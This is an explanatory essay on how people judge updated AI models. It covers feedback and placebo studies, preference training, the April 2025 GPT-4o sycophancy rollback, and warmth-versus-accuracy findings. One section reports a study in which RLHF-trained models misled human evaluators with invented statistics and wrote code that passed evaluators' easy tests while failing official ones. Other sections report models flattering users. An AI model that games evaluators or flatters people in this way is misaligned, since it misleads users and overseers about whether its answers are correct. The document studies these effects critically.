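People may also mistake an improvement in their own feedback for an improvement in the system's output. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot page with tools for giving feedback. Users can comment on particular sentences, ask the model to help them work out what is bothering them, and compare two answers side by side. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

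| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of feedback, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of the output, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Users' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

The difference in clarity is small enough to be due to chance, but participants said that FeedbackGPT made it easier to express their feedback. One noticed that the prompts had improved and believed that this had also improved the output. On average, though, participants rated the output almost the same with either page.

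Sharma and colleagues expect better feedback to produce better results once models use it more effectively. That may be true, but their study cannot show whether the texts improved, because only the participants rated them and each person used each page to write about a different topic. With 20 people, it could also have missed a moderate difference. Still, the users seem to have judged control and quality separately, since they felt more in control of the system but did not rate its work more highly.

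In everyday use, people may not look closely enough to make either judgment. The researchers also interviewed 16 chatbot users. One described checking results as "more of a gut check" than reading every line. Others said they just repeated a request when an answer was bad. Someone who does this learns little about whether a correction worked, since the second answer might have been different anyway.

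#### Seeing the system's reasons

Showing people why a system gave an answer gives them more to judge, but it can also frustrate them. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studied how explanations affect people's view of a model when they can or cannot give feedback. According to a survey of related research, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), the study found that explanations of a poor model increased people's frustration by exposing its flaws, while the chance to give feedback reduced it. People were most frustrated when they were shown the reasons for a mistake and had no way to respond.

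A person who is frustrated by a bad model may be judging it correctly, and one who feels better after giving feedback may be overlooking that the model is still bad. The calming effect of feedback doesn't necessarily contradict the lower trust in the face-detection experiment, because the two studies compared different things. In the face-detection experiment, everyone gave some feedback, and making repairs took more work than making marks.

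Explanations can help people judge a system they are teaching. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, showed people three sessions in which a program made predictions and received corrections. The examples, predictions and corrections were the same each time, but only the last two sessions included explanations, which highlighted the two most relevant pixels of each image. People's trust changed with the explanations, and the researchers judged the changes appropriate. An updated system can give the right answer for a bad reason, and a user who sees only the answer will not know that it may fail on the next case.

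The 2021 survey describes research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people all of a model's inner workings made them worse at noticing its flaws, probably because they had too much to take in.

#### Feedback that people choose to give

Both face-detection experiments required feedback on every photo, but real users can usually ignore a mistake, and mostly do. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only about 4% contained any feedback.

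Making feedback optional could strengthen or weaken the bias. People who comment only when something has gone badly wrong may remember those failures especially well. Or they may feel less burdened than workers who have to correct every box, and so be more forgiving. Neither study by Honeycutt and colleagues compared required with optional feedback. Making that comparison in ordinary use would be difficult, because people who choose to give feedback probably already differ from those who don't.

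### Expecting an improvement

A person who has just corrected a system, or changed one of its settings, has a reason to expect better results. Placebo experiments can show how much this expectation matters by itself. Researchers give people a control that does nothing useful, or tell them about help that does not exist, and test whether this affects their opinions.

The best-known experiment on controls comes from Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were. For some participants, the slider only shuffled the posts, yet it still raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no slider.

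Hsu, Koshy and colleagues tested the effect again on 762 people and found it was much smaller (*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, 2025). The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on the same scale. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users, which copied more of the original design, found no large effect either.

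The original slider may have offered a real benefit. Participants in the 2018 experiment saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider showed them others. In the later experiments, participants could see more posts just by scrolling. People can therefore like a setting that fails at its stated purpose because of something else it does. The same could happen with an AI system. A button labelled "improve this answer" gives the user a second answer to choose from, even if the request to improve has no effect on the model's output.

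Hsu and colleagues also looked for the cause of the small remaining effect. Only people who used a slider seemed more satisfied, and fewer than a third of those who had one used it. A button that only swapped the first two posts had no noticeable effect, and neither did shuffling the feed without telling anyone. The researchers think expectations are the best explanation, but they did not measure them because asking about expectations can change them. People who chose to use the slider may also have differed from those who ignored it.

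*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to doubt large effects. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made participants feel more likely to get the result they wanted, unless it actually made that result more likely. Choosing between equivalent lottery tickets is very different from correcting a chatbot, but the findings count against the idea that people generally become overoptimistic as soon as they have some control.

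#### Imaginary help from an AI

Descriptions of a system can also raise expectations. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles. Some believed that an AI was choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty for them, based on their mistakes or a video of their face. There was no such AI, and the difficulty was the same for everyone.

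In the first experiment, with 369 people, the description raised participants' expectations of how well they would do. In the second, 100 people did the puzzles both with and without the imaginary help. Afterwards they still believed the AI had helped them, and they rated their performance higher on the puzzles they thought they had done with it. Neither experiment found a significant difference in how many mistakes people made.

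This is probably close to what happens when a company announces an improved model and changes little. But it is easier to misjudge how much an AI has helped than to misjudge mistakes you can see. Participants in the puzzle experiments could not compare their results with what they would have achieved without the AI. The 2026 face-detection experiment, in effect, tested a placebo update on people who could see every mistake. Those who believed that the model was learning did not rate it as significantly more accurate than those who did not.

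The contrast suggests that expectations matter most when users have little other evidence. If people were wrongly told that a spelling checker had improved, they would probably not be fooled for long, since they can see the errors it misses. They might go on believing the same claim about an assistant's legal research, which most users cannot easily check. This is a guess based on comparing different experiments, and people judged their own performance in one and the system's accuracy in the other.

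High expectations can also backfire. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first saw other people's positive or negative ratings of video games. Positive ratings made people like a game more if it lived up to them, but judge it more harshly if it wasn't enjoyable. Users may likewise judge a poor update more harshly if the company oversold it.

### The likely bias for each kind of feedback

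The table shows how each form of feedback or control seems to affect users' judgment. The evidence ratings depend on the number of participants, whether another experiment had the same result, and whether anyone checked users' opinions against a correct answer.

| Feedback or control | Likely direction of bias | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marking results right or wrong | A constant system seems to get slightly worse | Weak to moderate: seen in face detection, with no group that gave no feedback |
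| Repairing obvious mistakes | The system seems less accurate and less trustworthy | Moderate: clear among 153 people, but only partly repeated among 107 |
| Choosing the words that should explain a verdict | No detectable effect of the feedback itself; estimates rose for everyone | Moderate: two experiments with 238 people in all |
| Editing an answer directly | More satisfaction, which may be justified | Weak: 15 people, and nobody checked the results |
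| Attaching comments, with help in writing them | More sense of control, but similar ratings of the output | Weak: 20 people |
| Seeing explanations with no way to respond | More frustration, especially with a poor model | Weak for judging accuracy, because frustration can be justified |
| Giving feedback only when one wants to | Unknown | None: no direct comparison with required feedback |
| Using a control that does nothing useful | Slightly more satisfaction | Good evidence that the effect is small on a social media feed; weak for AI systems |
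| Believing that an AI is helping | Higher ratings of one's own performance | Moderate for help that users cannot check |
| Believing that a system is learning from feedback | No detectable effect when mistakes are visible | Weak to moderate: 107 people, many of them only half convinced |

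## When the version users prefer is less accurate

The systems in the face-detection and textbook experiments never learned from anyone's corrections. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studied people whose ratings had changed the models they were judging. On average, these people preferred the models trained on ratings. Such a preference is good evidence about qualities readers can see, such as tone, length and style, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because a wrong answer can please people as much as a right one if they don't notice the error.

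### What training on ratings changed

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and rated the replies. Kirk and colleagues trained new models on those ratings, and in September 2025 they invited people back. The 530 who took part, from 52 countries, compared four models:

- a base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions
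- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings plus a short code for each person, which the software learned from that person's own ratings
- an untuned Llama model with a description of the person in its system prompt

The fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs of replies to the same message. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

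loss = -log σ( β × [ log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) - log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)) ] )

Here y₁ is the reply that the person preferred and y₂ is the other. π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. Training therefore makes preferred replies more likely and the others less likely. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy affects the result only if it affected which reply people preferred.

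Each participant held conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each model and picked their favourite. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They did not know which model was which, and the researchers shuffled the models' positions on the screen.

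| Model | Favourite after one reply | Rating compared with base (0 to 100 scale) | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned with the person's own code | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | | |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | -3.6 | -$0.22 |

The prices are the most that people said they would pay for a week's subscription, and no money changed hands.

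The preference for the tuned models is statistically clear but modest. When people picked either the personally tuned model or the base model, they picked the tuned one 59% of the time. Tuning the model to the individual raised its rating only about 1.5 points above what tuning on other people's ratings had already achieved. Preferences were also noisy, so a single user's favourite is uncertain evidence even of what that user likes. People ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of trials, although they were rating and ranking the same conversations.

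#### What the tuned models gave up

The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would pick a reply by 1.57, so 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%. The personally tuned model's advantage in odds was 46%, and that of the model tuned on everyone's ratings was 31%. Length could therefore account for much of the tuned models' advantage, particularly for the one tuned on everyone's ratings. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personally tuned model kept a significant lead.

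They also had another model, GPT-5.4, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Relationship-seeking here means acting like a friend instead of a tool, such as by claiming shared experiences. The table's last column shows the change in each trait multiplied by that trait's link with people's ratings, after adjusting for length and the other traits.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit of the trait | Points gained |
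|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The two tuned models led the two untuned ones by about 6.9 points on average. By a rough estimate, sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for about a quarter of that lead, and specific content, which most users presumably want, accounts for about a third. These estimates are based on correlations, since nobody varied one trait at a time.

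When a user became more flattering in one turn, the model also tended to become more sycophantic in the next, and vice versa. A small rise in sycophancy might therefore grow over a long conversation.

Kirk and colleagues found that training on ratings produced models that people preferred and that flattered them somewhat more. Their main results don't include a test of whether the answers were right, so they don't show whether the preferred models were less accurate.

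### Approval that rises without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and approval separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge answers from a model before and after it was trained on approval, then compared those verdicts with the known right answers. They describe this as the first systematic study of whether such training unintentionally makes a model better at convincing people when it is wrong.

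There were two tasks. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a short program that solved a hard problem. The researchers trained the models on stand-ins for human approval:

- For reading, one training signal imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments, and another imitated votes from Chatbot Arena.
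- For programming, the signal was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A pilot study had shown that people checking programs wrote only two or three simple tests each.

For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. All of them earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

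| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. To make the comparison in the last column fair, Wen and colleagues included only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After one kind of training, readers gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes in both cases, so they had not become lazier. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

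The trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. In the reading task, the original model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, while the trained model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's often failed the first one.

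#### Why approval can hide a decline

A simple model shows how this works. Let *a* be the share of a system's answers that are right, and *d* the share of wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong. If the user accepts everything else, then

approval = 1 - d × (1 - a)

Approval rises when the system makes fewer mistakes, but also when its mistakes become harder to spot. Suppose half of a system's programs are correct both before and after an update, but users go from spotting 70% of the faulty ones to spotting 52%, roughly as the programmers did. Approval then rises from 65% to 74%. The share of correct programs could fall to about 33% before approval dropped below 65%, so users who tracked only how often they were satisfied would not notice that the system had become less accurate.

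#### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found that the training had been badly handicapped. The software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The program that scored the model's answers during training did not see the passage. Such training can teach a model to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

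The critics then reran one of the three set-ups, the one with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and giving both the model and the scoring program the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it did not fall as the score rose. Access to the full passage therefore seems to explain most of the gain. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

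According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the information because people who check answers in practice don't have time to read everything either. That fairly describes many users, but the original paper does not mention the cuts, and a company would normally try to avoid them.

The criticism mainly concerns why the models became misleading. It is now doubtful that ordinary training on approval often produces models as misleading as these, and the size of the effect is probably inflated. But whatever the cause, careful evaluators with a financial reason to be right accepted more of the models' wrong answers, while the models' correctness stayed about the same. A user who receives an update is in the same position as those evaluators, and usually doesn't know how the company trained the model.

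The rerun also shows that approval and accuracy can rise together. Training on a signal derived from people's votes made the model much more accurate once both the model and the program that scored it had the passage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, relying on evidence that users approved of it, but withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Soon after the withdrawal, OpenAI said in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

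OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

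Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- Its automatic tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- It had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the update.
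- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

A few testers were uneasy about the update, but its test results were good and users were satisfied. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The company watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

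The users in the trial could tell whether a reply was pleasant, but one reply told them little about whether its praise was deserved. To judge that, a person told that their business plan is excellent would need to know how the model responds to bad plans. The testers spent much longer with the model, which may be why they sensed a change they couldn't name. OpenAI called the update noticeably sycophantic, so a milder version of the same change might well have stayed in place.

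#### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when users in a trial liked the new version. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and would let volunteers try some versions before release. It admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations. In its earlier post, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

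These were sensible plans, but the rule about blocking launches is hard to follow because the company would have to act on warnings as vague as the testers' were, even when the numbers were good and a release was due. Long-term satisfaction is also a form of preference, so measuring it should catch an update that people tire of but could miss one whose errors they never discover.

### How people rate sycophantic and warm models

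Sycophancy was common beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen, yet on average the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of cases. The study covers models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so this figure may not describe current assistants. However, PRISM-X suggests that the cause persists, since an ordinary method of training on people's ratings still increased sycophancy.

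Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how sycophancy affected them. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read one reply, which either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

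After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the first imagined-conflict experiment, the differences were 62% and 28%. The effects were about the same when participants believed a human had written the reply, and when the reply was friendly rather than machine-like.

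People nevertheless thought the sycophantic replies were better. In the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, which covers two of the experiments, participants in both rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In the live chat, the difference in quality ratings was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies that a random participant who used the sycophantic chatbot would have given a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time.

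Each participant saw only one kind of model, so the experiments don't show which one people would choose if they saw both. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the point of view of the other person in the quarrel less often, so someone who read its supportive reply alongside a critical one might notice the omission.

The standard of correctness also differs between the experiments. In the imagined conflicts, forum users had given a verdict, so participants who felt more in the right were moving away from a broad consensus. For the participants' own conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Nobody knows who was right in those, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been justified.

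#### A warmer tone and more wrong answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each reply in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and a small Llama model, on the rewritten replies, then compared them with the original models on questions with definite answers.

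The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions:

| Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

The error rate rose by an average of 7.4 points, from original rates of 4% to 35% across the models. The increase was 11 points when the question included a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models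 call this a hoax, but a warm model might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so fine-tuning had not generally damaged them. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warmth, or something that came with it in the rewritten replies, therefore seems to have caused the mistakes.

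A change to the system prompt can have a similar effect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper, two models that were only instructed to be warmer also made more mistakes, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. A company could therefore lower accuracy with an update it honestly describes as a change of tone.

Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer, but the study does not report which version people would rather use. It found that accuracy fell, while Cheng and colleagues found that ratings rose, and no experiment here measures both for the same update. Many users would plausibly prefer a warm model that is wrong slightly more often. A person who asks a few medical questions a month would be unlikely to notice seven or eight extra mistakes per hundred answers, even if they checked every one.

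#### Software that judges in place of people

Companies and researchers often ask another model which of two answers is better because it is cheaper than asking people, but the model can also prefer the worse answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared models' revisions of faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, a strong model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it had the complaint and 70% of the time when it did not. In cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the strong model's revisions and 54% for a weaker model's.

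Another program decided which problems were fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check. It agreed well on answers in which the researchers had planted an error, so the evidence there is better. In those cases, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time for the strong model and 81% for the weaker one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this weakness in the judge explains why earlier research, including that of Liu, Zhang and Choi, found little benefit in users' complaints.

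Software that simulates users has its own biases. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of their participants, talk with the four models and rank them. It put the models in the right order overall, but it matched the real person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It also ranked the model in the first position best in 45% of trials and the model in the last position best in 7%, although the positions were random.

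### When preference is the right standard

For some purposes, the version a user prefers is the better one for that user. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. These users wanted the conversational style they had grown used to, not the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

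Even if GPT-5 was right more often, someone who used ChatGPT to talk over their day could accept this and still correctly say that it was worse for them than the model it replaced. A better mathematics score matters little to a person who wants familiar company or a novelist who prefers one version's prose, and nobody is in a better position than these users to judge which version suits them.

Such preferences can also be stable enough to take seriously. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI system should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still matched their preferences. OpenAI said in its first post on the April update that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. When people want different things, offering a choice of versions or personalities makes more sense than trying to pick a single best one.

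This argument is strong for tone and style but weaker for companionship. A person may want a companion partly to feel better over the coming months or to get on better with their family, and they can't see those effects in the conversation. If an agreeable model makes them less willing to apologise to a friend, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, they may enjoy every conversation and still end up with less of what they wanted. Many people also want a companion that tells them the truth, but such a companion is hard to distinguish from one that only seems to.

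People also rarely use a chatbot for only one purpose. Someone who chose a version for its warmth may later ask it about a medicine, perhaps when they are sad, which is when the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests did worst compared with the originals. Although they chose well for conversation, their preference was a poor guide to how accurately that version would answer a question about medicine.

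### Can the user check what changed?

Users' preference for an updated version is more reliable when they can check the quality that the update changed. In the formula for approval, *d* measures this as the share of failures that the user would recognise. When *d* is close to 1, people who prefer the new version are probably right that it is better, but when *d* is low, their preference mostly reflects other things.

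| What may have changed | What checking would take | What a preference shows without that check |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length or layout | Reading a few replies | Whether the change suits this user |
| A program that the system writes | Running it, including on unusual cases | At most, that it works on the cases the user tried |
| Answers about a long document | Finding the relevant passages | How convincing the answers sound |
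| Medical or legal facts | Looking them up in a reliable source | How clear and reassuring the answers are |
| Advice about a quarrel | Hearing the other person's side | Largely whether the advice is agreeable |

An update often changes several of these qualities at once, so a user should apply the test to each quality separately. A shop owner who likes the new replies to customers can trust that judgment on politeness and length. If the replies also state delivery dates, the owner has to check some of them against the order records, because reading a reply doesn't show whether its date is right.

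Users who have learned to catch one version's mistakes may be much worse at judging the next. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often looked first for a familiar kind of error, such as code that reads past the end of a list. This worked on the original model's programs, but the trained model made fewer of these errors and wrote code that was harder to follow.

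## Deciding how far to rely on the new version

A user can judge an update correctly and still use the new version badly. They can know that the system is right more often without knowing which answers to accept, which to check and which jobs to do themselves. Experienced users mostly make these decisions by habit, based on what they learned about the old version, and an update that improves the system can still make those habits wrong.

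### Fewer errors, in new places

Suppose an insurance office uses software to read 100 claim forms a day. The old version misreads 20 forms, all of them handwritten. The staff know this, so they check every handwritten form, correct the errors and accept the typed forms without checking them. An update cuts the errors to 12, but eight of these are on typed forms.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
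| Forms misread | 20 | 12 |
| Errors on handwritten forms, which staff check | 20 | 4 |
| Errors on typed forms, which staff accept | 0 | 8 |
| Errors that slip through | 0 | 8 |

Staff who call the new version an improvement are right, since it reads 88 forms correctly instead of 80. But eight errors now get past them, up from none. They also waste more effort, because 16 of the 20 handwritten forms they check are now fine. An office that never checked anything would benefit, because its errors would fall from 20 to 12. The update harms only people who had learned the old version's weaknesses, until they learn the new version's.

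Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, describe this as a problem of compatibility between an update and the user's earlier experience. Their compatibility score is

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

For the insurance office, C is 72/80, or 90%. A score of 100% means the new version makes no new errors. An update with a lower score can still be compatible with a particular user if the new errors occur in cases that user already checks. Real language model updates do make new errors, and the "negative flips" that Sheng and Lu counted are the cases that lower C.

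#### A game with a changing adviser

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect of compatibility. They also describe the game in a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Or they could have the true label computed, which earned nothing but carried no risk of a loss.

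At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on every blue square. Halfway through, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. For others, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

Players did better after the compatible update than they would have without one. After the incompatible update, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule. Their results later steadied.

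Players can lose most of their earnings by keeping old habits after the update. Over 100 objects, a player who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents. In the worst case, all 15 of the new Marvin's errors would fall on objects that this player still accepted, and the player would earn only 65 × 4 - 15 × 16 = 20 cents. For someone who accepted every label, earnings would rise from nothing to 100 cents.

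Bansal and colleagues simulated this update in an experiment, with heavy penalties and errors that followed an unusually simple pattern. They found that people learn a pattern of errors more easily when it depends on only a few features and not on chance. A chatbot's errors usually depend on many features and a good deal of chance, so its users would probably take much longer to relearn where it fails.

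#### Training a new version to keep the old successes

Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was better in all six comparisons, but compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Most updates are much less drastic, so their scores are probably higher.

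The researchers then changed the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual penalty for wrong answers. D is the same penalty counted only on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets its weight. A new error is therefore penalized more than an old error that remains. This made the new model more compatible with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which developers had to give up accuracy to gain more compatibility.

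The value of compatibility depends on the user, because errors don't harm people who never meet the cases where they occur. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore tailors the training to each user. In one test, the "users" were groups of people in a data set, such as wives or grown-up children. One form of tailoring improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one group but worsened it by 21% for another, so personalising an update has its own risks.

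### Whether people learn how reliable a system is

Marvin's players could relearn because the game showed them the result of each decision, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often don't find out whether the advice was right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,057 people. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

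In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and group | People | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: learned the correct answers | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: did not learn them | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
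| 3: learned the correct answers | 106 | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: did not learn them | 97 | 38% | | 48% |
| 4: model as adviser, learned the correct answers | 140 | 90% | 55% | |
| 4: person as adviser, learned the correct answers | 123 | 51% | 45% | |

In the third experiment, 203 of the 420 participants had a conversation and the other 217 got a one-line hint instead. The fourth had 386 participants, 123 of whom acted as advisers.

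When people learned the correct answers, they relied much more on a model that had been right than on one that had been wrong. When they didn't learn the answers, the model's record made no significant difference. The third experiment provides the best evidence because it randomly assigned people to learn the answers or not. The one-line hints produced a similar pattern, with lower reliance overall. Among people who learned the answers, reliance was 25% for a model that had been right and 6% for one that had been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% among those who did not.

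The switching rates in the first two experiments are high partly because participants had been unsure about the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, participants started out 95% confident in a correct answer, and almost none would have switched by chance. Yet nearly half of those who had not learned the correct answers switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong all four times.

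None of these advisers was updated between conversations, so the experiments measure how people learn about one system. But if people need outside evidence to recognise a system that is always wrong, they are unlikely to adjust when a system's accuracy falls from 88% to 80%, which should be much harder to notice.

The fifth question of the third experiment also resembles a bad update, because an adviser that had always been right argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 67% of the people who had seen proof of its good record and 38% of those who had not. Learning the correct answers helped people resist a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to be misled when a good one went wrong. A user who has carefully checked an old version would face the same risk if the new version were worse.

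#### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the model from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin cautiously and gain trust as it proved itself. On the first question of the fourth experiment, before the model had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. A good record raised this to 90%, which was not a significant change, while a mixed record lowered it considerably. If people treat a new version the same way, they will rely on it heavily until they see it fail.

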